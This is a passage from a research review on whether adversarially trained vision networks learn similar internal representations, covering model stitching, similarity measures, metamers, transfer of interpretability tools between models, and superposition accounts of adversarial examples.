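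Joining robust and standard networks usually failed, even when the join was adversarially trained. With a standard front and a robust end, some robustness survived if only the first layers were standard, but none survived if the join was at about the middle or later. With a robust front and a standard end, joins in the first half also failed. When α was 1, some of the failed networks put most pictures into a single class, which is useless even though it guarantees 10% accuracy under any attack.

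#### Why late layers are easy to join

The one clear exception was the last few layers of a standard network, which could replace those of a robust network with almost no loss of robustness. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that by this depth, any trained classifier has sorted pictures into clusters by class. A simple map can then match ten clusters in one network to ten in another, regardless of which features produced them.

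A test of this joined CIFAR-10 networks to one trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Both tasks have ten classes, but there is little reason to expect a network that recognises frogs and lorries to share late features with one that recognises digits. The last layers were still interchangeable when the join was trained on the front network's task. Inverted images supported the same conclusion. A network with robust early layers and standard late ones gave inverted images at least as recognisable as those from the complete robust network, so the late layers had preserved detailed information about the picture.

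Successful stitching near the output may therefore show only that two networks sort pictures into the same number of classes. The retrained classifiers in the 2025 re-test have a related problem, because they also used a trained linear map just before the output. The joins in early and middle layers are better evidence that robust networks learn the same features. In those layers, two robust networks were compatible, but a robust network and a standard one mostly weren't.

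#### How much a successful join shows

The researchers later found a serious problem with training the join on the task itself. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024), they joined layers within a single network and checked whether the method rated each layer as most similar to itself. It did so in only 64% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24% for a small vision transformer. The join could produce activations that gave the right labels but were unlike any the end network normally receives.

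They found that direct matching was safer. It trains the join to reproduce the end network's usual activations, and it passed the self-comparison every time. The discovery casts more doubt on the successes from 2023 than on the failures, because a flexible join is much more likely to make different representations look compatible than to make compatible ones look different, provided its training works.

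*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) addresses a further weakness by combining stitching with the inverted images that Nanda and colleagues used. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg invert each training picture through the front network and train the join so that the stitched network responds to the inverted image as the complete end network does. They then test the stitched network on real pictures.

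Suppose the front network represents an inverted image as a cat, but the end network represents it as a frog. The join learns to turn the front network's activations for a cat into the end network's response to a frog, so the stitched network gives the wrong answer for a real cat. If both networks have the same invariances, the end network also represents the inverted image as a cat, and the join works on real pictures.

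As a check, the researchers trained one network on pictures where the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. Ordinary stitching, including direct matching, showed high similarity between its deep layers and those of a normal network, although the two relied on different cues. When inverted images were used, similarity quickly fell to chance.

When Athanasiadis and colleagues re-examined robust and standard networks, they found differences that ordinary stitching had hidden. Pairs of robust networks were consistently the most similar for ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer. The same was true on a 100-class version of ImageNet, with ResNet-18 and a larger transformer. This is the strongest evidence so far that robust networks match in their inner layers, because a high score requires both compatible activations and shared invariances. However, the two networks in each robust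 pair differed only in their random initialisation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the match extends across architectures or training methods.

### Similarity from layer to layer

STIR gives similar results for pairs of networks that differ only in their random initialisation. Nanda and colleagues found that standard networks shared many invariances in early layers but fewer in later ones, while networks trained with Mądry's method shared many at almost every depth.

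The results change when the networks differ in width. Cianfarani and colleagues compared Wide ResNets on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with the widest having ten times as many channels as the narrowest. The early layers of the robust networks were similar across widths, but their deepest layers varied a lot. Standard networks were more similar in their deep layers than in their early ones. If these results are typical, the penultimate layer is a poor place to look for convergence among robust networks on CIFAR-10, at least with ordinary images. Klabunde and colleagues likewise found no significant rise in CKA in that layer.

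One reason may be that wide robust networks memorise their training pictures. The widest network correctly labelled 98.9% of attacked training pictures but only 48.9% of attacked validation pictures. The narrowest labelled 50.9% and 42.9% correctly. Cianfarani and colleagues also found signs that this overfitting mainly affects the later layers. The earlier layers may therefore fit the hypothesis best, since networks have had less opportunity to memorise particular pictures there.

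High CKA between early layers needs some caution, because the layers within a robust network are also unusually similar to one another, even when they are far apart. In standard networks, similar layers tend to form separate blocks, but these blocks almost disappear after adversarial training. So a high score between the tenth layers of two robust networks may not mean they have the same function, since the tenth layer of one might score nearly as high against the twentieth layer of the other. A useful control would check whether each layer matches its counterpart better than it matches the other network's remaining layers.

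Cianfarani and colleagues found very little similarity between robust and standard networks at any depth, which broadly agrees with the failed joins. They also found that attacks hardly disturb the first layers, even in a standard network, and in some networks this was true of the first third of the layers. This may explain why a robust network could still use the output of a standard network's first few layers.

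### An experiment that varies all the conditions together

None of these studies can separate the effects of training method, norm, architecture and layer. Nanda and colleagues compared methods mainly within one architecture, Athanasiadis and colleagues used several architectures but paired only networks that shared one, and Balogh and Jelasity stitched only networks of the same design. One study could train networks with every combination of, for example, three robust methods, two norms and three architectures, each from three random starts. That would require 54 robust networks, plus standard networks of the same designs for comparison.

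Comparing networks trained against different attacks at the same budget, ε, would be unfair because the attacks can differ in strength. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them against one of three attacks at one of five budgets. One attack moved every pixel by ε. Another, which they called the ℓ∞ attack, moved only the most sensitive pixel by the full ε and the others by less. At the same ε, the first attack lowered a standard network's accuracy by 23 points and the second by 5.5.

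This difference reversed the ranking of the defences. Networks trained against the weaker ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under that attack, so they appeared the most robust. But across all the attacks, their penultimate-layer representations moved furthest at medium and higher budgets. At the highest budget, only 30% of attacked pictures still had their originals among their ten nearest neighbours. A crossed study should therefore choose budgets that produce similar robustness under the same set of attacks. Otherwise, a difference between methods might just reflect how robust the networks are.

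The researcher could then measure STIR in both directions at several depths, on typical inverted images and on hostile ones with a limited change. Pairs that differ only in their random starts would provide a baseline for similarity. If these pairs scored 0.94 and pairs with different training methods scored 0.90, the method would hardly matter. If the pairs with different methods scored 0.5 instead, studying one robust network would mostly reveal what its own training method produces. The same comparison for norm and architecture would show which kinds of robust network have similar representations, and the scores at each depth would show where those representations differ.

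Stitching would provide a check on compatibility, but it takes a lot of computing time. Balogh and Jelasity needed about three hours on one graphics processor to train and test an adversarial join at one layer of ResNet-18. The 54 networks form 1,431 pairs, so at that rate, joining every pair in both directions at eight layers would take nearly eight years of processor time. STIR should take much less, because one set of inverted images from a reference network can be reused for every target. A researcher could calculate STIR for all the pairs and stitch only a sample, including those where STIR is unexpectedly high or low.

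## Whether an explanation found in one network carries over to another

Similarity between robust networks saves researchers work only if findings about one network also hold for others. Klabunde and colleagues say universality would simplify interpretability research because findings would carry over in this way. But two networks can be similar enough for some kinds of findings to carry over and not others.

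### What each kind of explanation needs

Suppose a researcher has studied network A and wants to apply the findings to network B:

| Finding about A | What B needs for the finding to carry over |
|---|---|
| This neuron detects ears | A neuron that responds to the same pictures |
| Some direction in the layer stands for ears | A representation that a linear map can match to A's, at least along that direction |
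| The network relies on ears and ignores tails | The same response to the same features, as measured on inverted images |
| This circuit builds the ear feature from edges and fur | Matching features in every layer involved, with similar connections between them |
| Hiding the ears will change the label | The same reliance on ears, and a final classifier that uses it in the same way |

Even a CKA of 1 guarantees only the second of these, because it means that every direction in A has a counterpart in B on the tested pictures. The neurons may still not match, and the two networks may rely on different features, compute the same representation differently in their earlier layers, or assign different labels from it, as robust networks often do.

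### The same arrangement with different neurons

Let network A have two neurons, one with an activation e that measures ears and one with an activation t that measures tails. Network B also has two neurons, which carry the normalised sum and difference of A's:

$$b_1 = \frac{e+t}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{e-t}{\sqrt2}$$

Network B's representation is network A's rotated by 45 degrees, so their CKA similarity is 1. The claim "Neuron 1 detects ears" is true of A but false of B, whose first neuron responds just as strongly to a tail. The claim "Some direction encodes ears" is true of both, because adding the outputs of B's two neurons and dividing by √2 recovers the ear signal, e.

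The difference matters when the researcher tries to change what a network represents. Switching off neuron 1 in A sets the ear reading to 0 and doesn't affect the tail reading. In B, it changes the ear reading from e to (e − t)/2 and the tail reading from t to (t − e)/2. For a picture with ears and no tail (e = 1, t = 0), the ear reading becomes 1/2 and the tail reading becomes −1/2. To remove only the ears from B, the researcher has to change both neurons together, along the direction that encodes ears.

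### A small difference that decides the label

Directions can fail to carry over too, if CKA is slightly below 1. Suppose two networks share one feature with a squared norm of 100, meaning that its squared activations add up to 100 over all the test pictures. Each network also has a private feature with a squared norm of 1, and all three features are uncorrelated. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\;\sqrt{100^2+1^2}} = \frac{10000}{10001} \approx 0.9999$$

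Suppose there are 100 pictures, and the shared feature is +1 or −1 on each picture while the private ones are +0.1 or −0.1. The shared feature separates animals from vehicles, and each network uses its private feature to split both groups in two, which makes four classes. The private activations are small, but a classifier can compensate by giving them ten times the weight. Because the private features are uncorrelated, the two networks choose the same class for exactly half of the pictures. Both could even be 75% accurate, if they never mislabelled the same picture.

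Other measures are a little more sensitive to the difference. The Procrustes score that Klabunde and colleagues used would be 0.93 here. A linear map fitted from A to B would account for 99% of the variation in B's activations but none of the variation in B's private feature. An explanation of how A tells the two kinds of animal apart would therefore be false of B, even though the two representations would look interchangeable on nearly every summary measure.

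### What carries over between standard networks

Most of the evidence on individual neurons, circuits and directions comes from standard networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared language models trained from five random starts by correlating the activations of every pair of neurons across the models over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently had counterparts in the other models that responded to the same inputs. These "universal" neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

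Universal neurons, though only 1 to 5% of the total, may have a large effect on a model's predictions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), switching off these neurons changed the model's predictions markedly, while switching off all the others changed them little. Explaining only the universal neurons might therefore cover the ones that affect predictions most, at least in GPT-2.

The general algorithm that circuits implement seems to carry over between networks better than the details do. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to compose the elements of a group, for example to work out which single rotation is equivalent to two rotations in a row. Every network they examined used a version of the same algorithm, built from a family of features and circuits that they could fully describe. But which of these each network learned, and in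 what order, was arbitrary. Studying one network would therefore help researchers know what to look for in another, but they would still have to analyse the second network to find which features and circuits it had learned.

In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) split the activations of each layer in a set of vision networks into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, and tried to predict each component from the activations of other networks. The networks differed in random starting weights, architecture or training task. Most of the more than 200,000 components were close to unpredictable, but a small subset, found at every depth, appeared in nearly all the networks. The most widely shared components in late layers grouped pictures by meaning, such as food, sports and animals.

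Chen and Bonner also found a case in which a few shared directions dominated a similarity score. When they reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components, its similarity to human brain activity stayed about the same or rose slightly. A component's size doesn't reliably show whether it is shared, since some of the ten largest in a layer were no more universal than components that ranked far lower.

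*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise found both shared and model-specific concepts in three vision networks. It used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. None of these studies tested whether adversarial training makes networks share more of their concepts.

### What carries over between robust networks

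The best evidence on robust networks concerns which features they respond to and which they ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied this using metamers, which are inputs that produce nearly the same activations at one stage of a network as a natural picture or sound does. An inverted image is a kind of metamer, but Feather and colleagues started from random noise rather than from another photograph. They showed each network's metamers to all the other networks and recorded how often those networks recognised the original class.

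Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained ResNet-50s more often than those from a standard one, and the same was true of speech networks. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a network. If training had only replaced them with new ones, other networks wouldn't have recognised the metamers more often. This supports the idea that a list of the features one robust network uses would carry over to another.

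Across 25 adversarially trained vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's robustness and how well people recognised its metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099). How well people recognised a network's metamers closely matched how well other networks did, so the most robust network may not be the most representative one.

Whether an explanation carries over also depends on architecture. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) built each metamer from several networks in turn, to cancel out features peculiar to any one of them. One group had three robust convolutional networks and another had four robust transformers. They then tested the metamers on about 25 networks outside the group. Those networks could still easily recognise late-stage metamers from the robust convolutional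 networks. Late-stage metamers from the robust transformers looked natural to a person, but other networks often misclassified them.

Four robust transformers apparently shared invariances that many other networks lacked, which counts against the idea that robust networks converge whatever their architecture. The evidence would be stronger if all the networks doing the recognising had been robust. Lukas and colleagues point out that slight changes in a picture's statistics can mislead these networks even when a person can easily identify the picture, so some of the failures may be due to the recognising networks' fragility.

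A result on classification gives more support to convergence. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measured how strongly each picture's representation favours one class over another, and correlated these measurements between networks. Among nine robust ImageNet networks of various architectures, the correlation averaged 0.69 for those with similar adversarial training. Their correlations with standard networks were much lower. At 0.69, one robust network's evidence for a class accounts for about half of the variation in another's. Predictions about behaviour based on one network should therefore hold fairly often for another, but will also fail fairly often.

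There is indirect evidence that neurons match too. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) took pairs of robust CIFAR-100 networks with the same architecture and looked for a path between their weights along which every intermediate network is also robust. Robust accuracy dropped partway along the path, but reordering one network's neurons to line up with the other's made the drop much smaller. This suggests that many neurons had rough counterparts, though it doesn't show that any matched pair detects the same thing.

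No published study up to late 2026 appears to have matched individual features or circuits across independently trained robust networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) comes fairly close. It trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s with ε values of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and found that the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. This comparison of reconstruction accuracy doesn't show whether two robust networks have the same features.

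### The reply that a map is cheap to fit

Defenders of the modified universality hypothesis can accept that neurons don't match and still claim that analysing one network is enough. If two representations have the same arrangement, a researcher can show both networks the same unlabelled pictures, fit a linear map between their activations and use it to translate every finding about a direction from one network to the other. In the example with ears and tails, two suitable pictures would be enough to find the rotation.

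The strongest support for this reply comes from ordinary language models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred three tools between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, covering up to 110 ordered pairs of models. The first tool is a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. The second is a correctness direction, which picks the best answer to a multiple-choice question. The third detects whether a review is positive.

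Armstrong and colleagues measured success as recovery, the effect of the carried tool as a share of the effect of the target model's own tool:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here E₀ is the result without a tool. Recovery depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map (averages in per cent, with ARC and TruthfulQA being two tests of the correctness direction):

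| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2 | −66 | 15 |
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102 | 88 | 98 |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to reach 102%. Random directions passed through the map recovered almost none of the effect, so the map wasn't turning arbitrary directions into refusal directions.

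#### Why the choice of data matters

Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern with a coverage score. If δ is the direction to be carried, X the centred activations used to fit the map and λ a small penalty that keeps the map's weights from growing too large, then

$$c = \frac{\|\delta\,(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

When λ is very small, c is the proportion of δ's length that lies along directions in which the fitting data vary. Armstrong and colleagues proved that if the two models correspond linearly, the angle θ between the carried direction and the correct one satisfies sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²). Here κ depends on the pair of models and is 1 when the correspondence is a rotation. In practice, refusal directions with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those with c below 0.8 recovered 4%.

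The same thing would happen with the ears and tails. Suppose a researcher fits the map on photographs in which every cat shows both or neither, so that e always equals t. The data then vary only along the sum of A's two neurons, so they don't determine where the map should send the difference. A's ear direction has a coverage of 0.71, and the map carries it to B's neuron 1, which responds equally to ears and tails. That is 45 degrees away from B's true ear direction, the largest error the formula allows. Features that occur together in photographs, which led Jones and colleagues to use inverted images, therefore cause errors in the map too.

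A map fitted between two networks can fail on new domains even when their CKA is high. The language models had an average CKA of 0.84 in their middle layers, yet maps fitted on questions from one domain did worse on the other eight domains than guessing the average activation. Fitting a map takes little compute, but the researcher has to know which inputs bring out the feature of interest and collect examples in which it varies independently.

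#### What a successful map leaves open

A direction that two networks share may have little influence on what either does. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the shared part of language models' representations contains information about whether an answer is correct. Removing that information changed only 1.5% of predictions, or 5.5% on problems that most of the models answered correctly. Armstrong and colleagues tested refusal by changing the models' behaviour, but they used the correctness and sentiment tools only to read activations, so their evidence that causal effects carry over is limited to refusal.

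A good overall fit isn't enough either. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) fitted a map between language models, and the map's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real activations. Injecting the translated activations still failed to pass information from one model to the other. The receiving model already had the full context in its prompt, so the injection may have had little to add.

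Features may carry over along with their descriptions. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder for four language models of about a billion parameters each. It explained 96.6% as much variation as separate autoencoders, and descriptions of its features applied across the models. The researchers could also attach a new model without changing the existing features. The training pushes the models to select the same features, so some of the match comes from the method. But if the models had little in common, forcing them to share features should have reduced accuracy much more.

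More complex tools would save more work if they carried over too. One example is the tool in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers a plain-English question about them. Armstrong and colleagues moved only single directions and didn't test circuits or features from sparse autoencoders, which they think may need a different kind of map.

All of this work used ordinary language models. If a map that takes little compute can transfer directions between them, researchers may not need robustness for that purpose. Robustness would still be useful if it made more directions transfer, or made two networks more likely to respond to the same features in the input.

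### Adversarially trained language models

The closest study of features and circuits in robust language models is Elimadi (2026), *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Elimadi started from one copy of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and continued its training in seven ways, six of them adversarial. Words can't change by a tiny amount as pixels can, so the attack used in adversarial training changes the vectors that represent the words inside the model.

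The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". All seven models chose the right name more than 99% of the time. In the most robust one, 26% fewer sparse-autoencoder features were active at the relevant words. Elimadi also looked for the circuit responsible by counting how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections are needed to reproduce its behaviour. Reproducing 90% of that behaviour took 1,000 connections in the robust model and 4,000 in the standard one. Reproducing 95% took 2,000 and 16,000.

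Smaller circuits should be easier to analyse, but Elimadi compared their sizes, not which connections they contain. Two circuits of 1,000 randomly chosen connections each would share about 31. Even a large overlap between these models would be weak evidence of convergence, because their connections all came from the same original model. A proper comparison would need robust language models trained separately from different random starts. Researchers would also have to match the models' components before comparing circuits, since the third attention head in one model may not do the same job as the third in another.

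### A direct test

The hypothesis most needs an experiment that uses an explanation of one robust network to predict the effects of changing another. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* comes closest, because it also measured how strongly changes computed on one model affect others. But it changed the input, not the representation, and had no explanation to test.

The full experiment could use networks that already exist:

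1. Take two robust networks with different architectures, such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 at ε = 3.
2. Explain the first one. For example, find a direction that stands for fins, remove it from the activations and record which classes lose the most accuracy.
3. Fit a map to the second network on unlabelled pictures in which fins vary independently of other features, and use it to carry the direction over.
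4. Write down which classes should suffer in the second network and by how much, then remove the carried direction and check.
5. Do the same with standard versions of both architectures.

The recovery formula would put the results on a common scale. Suppose removing the second network's own fin direction lowers its accuracy on fish from 80% to 40%, and removing the carried direction instead lowers it to 50%. Recovery is then 30/40, or 75%. This also makes the comparison with standard networks fairer, because each network's result is relative to the effect of removing its own direction.

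Removing a direction from a middle layer would test more of the network's processing than removing one from the penultimate layer. Only the final classifier remains after the penultimate layer, so the researcher should also try the original and retrained classifiers there. The features should include some that account for little variation, because a high CKA can hide them. Pictures designed to make the two networks disagree would also help. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used such pictures to show that robust networks' category boundaries are still far from people's, despite earlier signs of a close match.

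If recovery were 75% between robust networks and 30% between standard ones, robust training would make explanations easier to reuse. If it were 90% for both, explanations would carry over, but robustness wouldn't be the reason. If it were low for both, similarity scores would not reliably indicate whether one analysis applies to several networks. Transferring directions from a robust network to a standard one would also test Jones's wider claim that a single robust network can provide insight into every other network.

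## What convergence would explain about adversarial robustness

Jones hoped that convergence would let researchers reuse explanations and that, by studying one robust network, they might also come "closer to understanding the nature of adversarial robustness itself". This depends on why robust networks become alike. Researchers explain adversarial examples in several ways, and each explanation implies a different reason for robust networks to converge, so the same similarity scores could have quite different interpretations.

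### Fewer features to choose from

Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial training makes networks stop using brittle features, which predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to reverse. If there are many brittle features and each standard network uses a different selection of them, adversarial training removes much of what makes networks differ, as in the earlier example where only 8 of 100 useful features were robust.

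If this is right, convergence would achieve much of what Jones hoped for. The features in one robust network would be those that are present in the photographs and that an attacker can't reverse within the budget. Robustness would then depend largely on the photographs and the budget, and a researcher could learn about it from any robust network.

The explanation only works if standard networks differ in their non-robust features. If two standard networks used exactly the same ones, removing them wouldn't make the networks more alike. But Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between networks because any two networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

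Measured transfer rates suggest that the sharing is partial. Only 15% of Springer and colleagues' attacks on a standard ResNet-50 carried over to a revised version of the same design. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports higher rates between CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random initialisation, with 52% of ℓ∞ attacks and 82% of ℓ2 attacks carrying over.

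Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, such as average brightness, one can invent another that has the same value on all real pictures but reverses after a tiny change to the picture. By the definition, this invented feature is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features. Which ones matter then depends on which features networks learn easily, as well as on the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes some artificial features of this kind, but argue that such features can't explain their experiments, because networks trained on them wouldn't do well on ordinary pictures.

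### Flaws that belong to a single network

Nakkiran's main point is that some adversarial examples exploit no feature of the data at all. To make them, Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 to attack, f, and ten more from other random starts, f₁ to f₁₀. The search then looked for a small change that would make f choose a wrong class t while the other ten kept the correct class y:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x+\delta),\,y)$$

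These attacks fooled f about 99% of the time. When Nakkiran tried them on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the search, only 0.8% of the ℓ∞ attacks and 1.7% of the ℓ2 attacks produced the chosen wrong label. Each network therefore has many weaknesses that other networks lack.

Nakkiran repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures to check whether the altered pictures contained useful features. Nakkiran altered every training picture towards the next class in the list and labelled it as that class, so a picture of a cat might contain a faint pattern for "deer" and have the label "deer". A new network would label ordinary deer correctly if it learned from the pattern, but would call ordinary cats deer if it learned from the visible cat. With ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, the new network labelled 23.7% of test pictures correctly and gave the next class for 40.4%. With Nakkiran's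 attacks, the figures were 2.5% and 75.9%, so the network had learned almost nothing about the real classes from the patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues saw the result as support for their view of transfer, because attacks that didn't transfer contained nothing another network could learn.

Nakkiran's second example has no brittle features in the data. Each picture is almost entirely black (−1) or white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through its 10,000 training pictures. But once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, a change of just 0.01 altered its answer on almost all test pictures.

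Robust networks would probably converge on this task. Two white pictures differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel, so the picture halfway between them is within 0.1 of both. A network that is robust at 0.1 around both pictures must give them the same label, because otherwise it would have to give the halfway picture two labels. Robust training therefore prevents the network from memorising the wrong labels and leaves little to learn except brightness. Convergence here would come from removing flaws, with no brittle features involved.

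Removing flaws could also explain part of the rise in similarity on inverted images, since inversion through a standard network may exploit flaws that other networks lack. But such flaws should have little effect on ordinary photographs, and similarity rose on those too for the full ImageNet, so flaws can't be the whole explanation there. This explanation fits CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 better, where Klabunde and colleagues found a consistent rise only on inverted images. However, the removal of brittle features that appear alongside robust ones could produce the same pattern.

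If flaws were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, researchers would learn less about robustness from convergence. The features that robust networks share would be ones that standard networks also have. Robust networks would be robust because they lacked certain weaknesses, and a researcher couldn't see that by listing one network's features.

### Interference between features

A different account starts with how a network stores its features. A layer with 512 neurons has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, which researchers call superposition, some of the directions must overlap. Let feature i have direction vᵢ, of length 1, and activation aᵢ. The network's reading of feature j is then

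$$r_j = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features.

Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and each changes by 0.05. Each change shifts the target's reading by only 0.005. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about √50 × 0.005, or 0.035. An attacker can choose the signs so that the shifts add up to 50 × 0.005, or 0.25. A network that filters out readings below 0.1 would almost always remove the random interference, but not the attack. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05, changing the other features as well as the target raises the effect on the target's reading from 0.05 to 0.30.

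*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. It found that as superposition formed in small networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable, and that their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, extended this work with toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. When features were rarely active, the models stored more features and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust models as in the robust ones.

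Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis found that autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet-18s better, and took this as a sign of less superposition, since overlapping features are harder to separate. But a very robust network discards a lot of detail, so its activations may vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap. A second result fits the interference account better. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, ordinary pictures activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and attacked pictures activated 351, as if the attack had worked by slightly changing many features at once.

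Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to decide which of several groups of inputs had the largest total, and gave the networks fewer dimensions than there were groups. They calculated the best possible attack from the angles between the features, and the attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When there were as many dimensions as groups, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

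They also tested vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier. An attack that makes a network classify a lorry as a car also changes its scores for unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. When the narrow layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, interference predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only cause, and that it may be a minor one in networks with dimensions to spare.

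#### How less superposition could make networks alike

Superposition can make networks differ even if they store the same features. Suppose two networks each store seven equally strong features in two dimensions, evenly spaced around a circle. The features can go round the circle in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and each order produces its own pattern of interference. In seven dimensions, both networks could put all the features at right angles. Any two such arrangements differ only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA ignores, so the networks would score 1.

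If robust training reduces superposition, robust networks may have fewer possible arrangements of features. This is an inference, since neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues tested whether separately trained robust networks become more alike. Stevinson and colleagues left the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as a property of a feature, given the data and the perturbation budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how its direction lies relative to the directions that decide the label. If so, a list of a robust network's features wouldn't explain its robustness. A researcher would also need the angles between the features' directions, and convergence would mean that robust networks share those angles as well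 as the features.

### Which features robust training removes

Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposing that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

Elimadi used toy models with the same 100 features and 20 dimensions as Gorton and Lewis, but built the difference between robust and non-robust features into the data. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features, meant to be robust, by 6.0, and those of the other 70, meant to be non-robust, by 0.2. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 features. The standard model dropped none at the two highest levels.

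The result is very clean, but the design makes any other result unlikely. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 in these data. That is at least four times the largest value a non-robust feature takes, so the attacker could erase or fake any of them. An active robust feature, by contrast, has a value of about 5. Ignoring a non-robust feature also adds very little error, because the squared error is 900 times smaller than for a robust one. The experiment shows that adversarial training can sort features in this way when they differ enormously, but there may be no such gap between features in photographs.

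#### When features are interchangeable

Another of Elimadi's experiments shows a weakness in any argument that robust networks converge because they represent fewer features. All 100 features had the same range of values and the same importance, so nothing in the data made one a better choice than another. The adversarially trained models still dropped more features than the standard ones, and tended to drop those with the most harmful interference. Which features ended up with harmful interference must have depended on the random initialisation, so another robust model could well have dropped different ones.

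In that situation, robust training could make networks less alike. Suppose each standard network keeps 80 of 100 interchangeable features and each robust network keeps 40, all chosen at random. On average, two standard networks would share 64 features, or 80% of what each has, while two robust networks would share 16, or 40%. With Elimadi's unequal features, every robust network would presumably keep the same 30.

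Networks therefore converge only if the data determine which features survive. Stevinson and colleagues found that data similarly affect how networks with ordinary training arrange their features. When the inputs were independent, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over between them. When inputs were active in pairs, 33% did. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours were often active together, the networks arranged their features almost identically and 98% of attacks carried over.

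Real photographs contain many such regularities, which plausibly single out many features. But some robust features may be interchangeable. For example, a network could recognise a cat by its ears or its tail, both of which are large enough to survive an attack. If either is enough on its own, robust networks may differ in which one they use.

#### When robust training adds features

Robust training doesn't always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer effectively uses. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the layer, calculated each feature's share p of the total activation, and took

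$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6.

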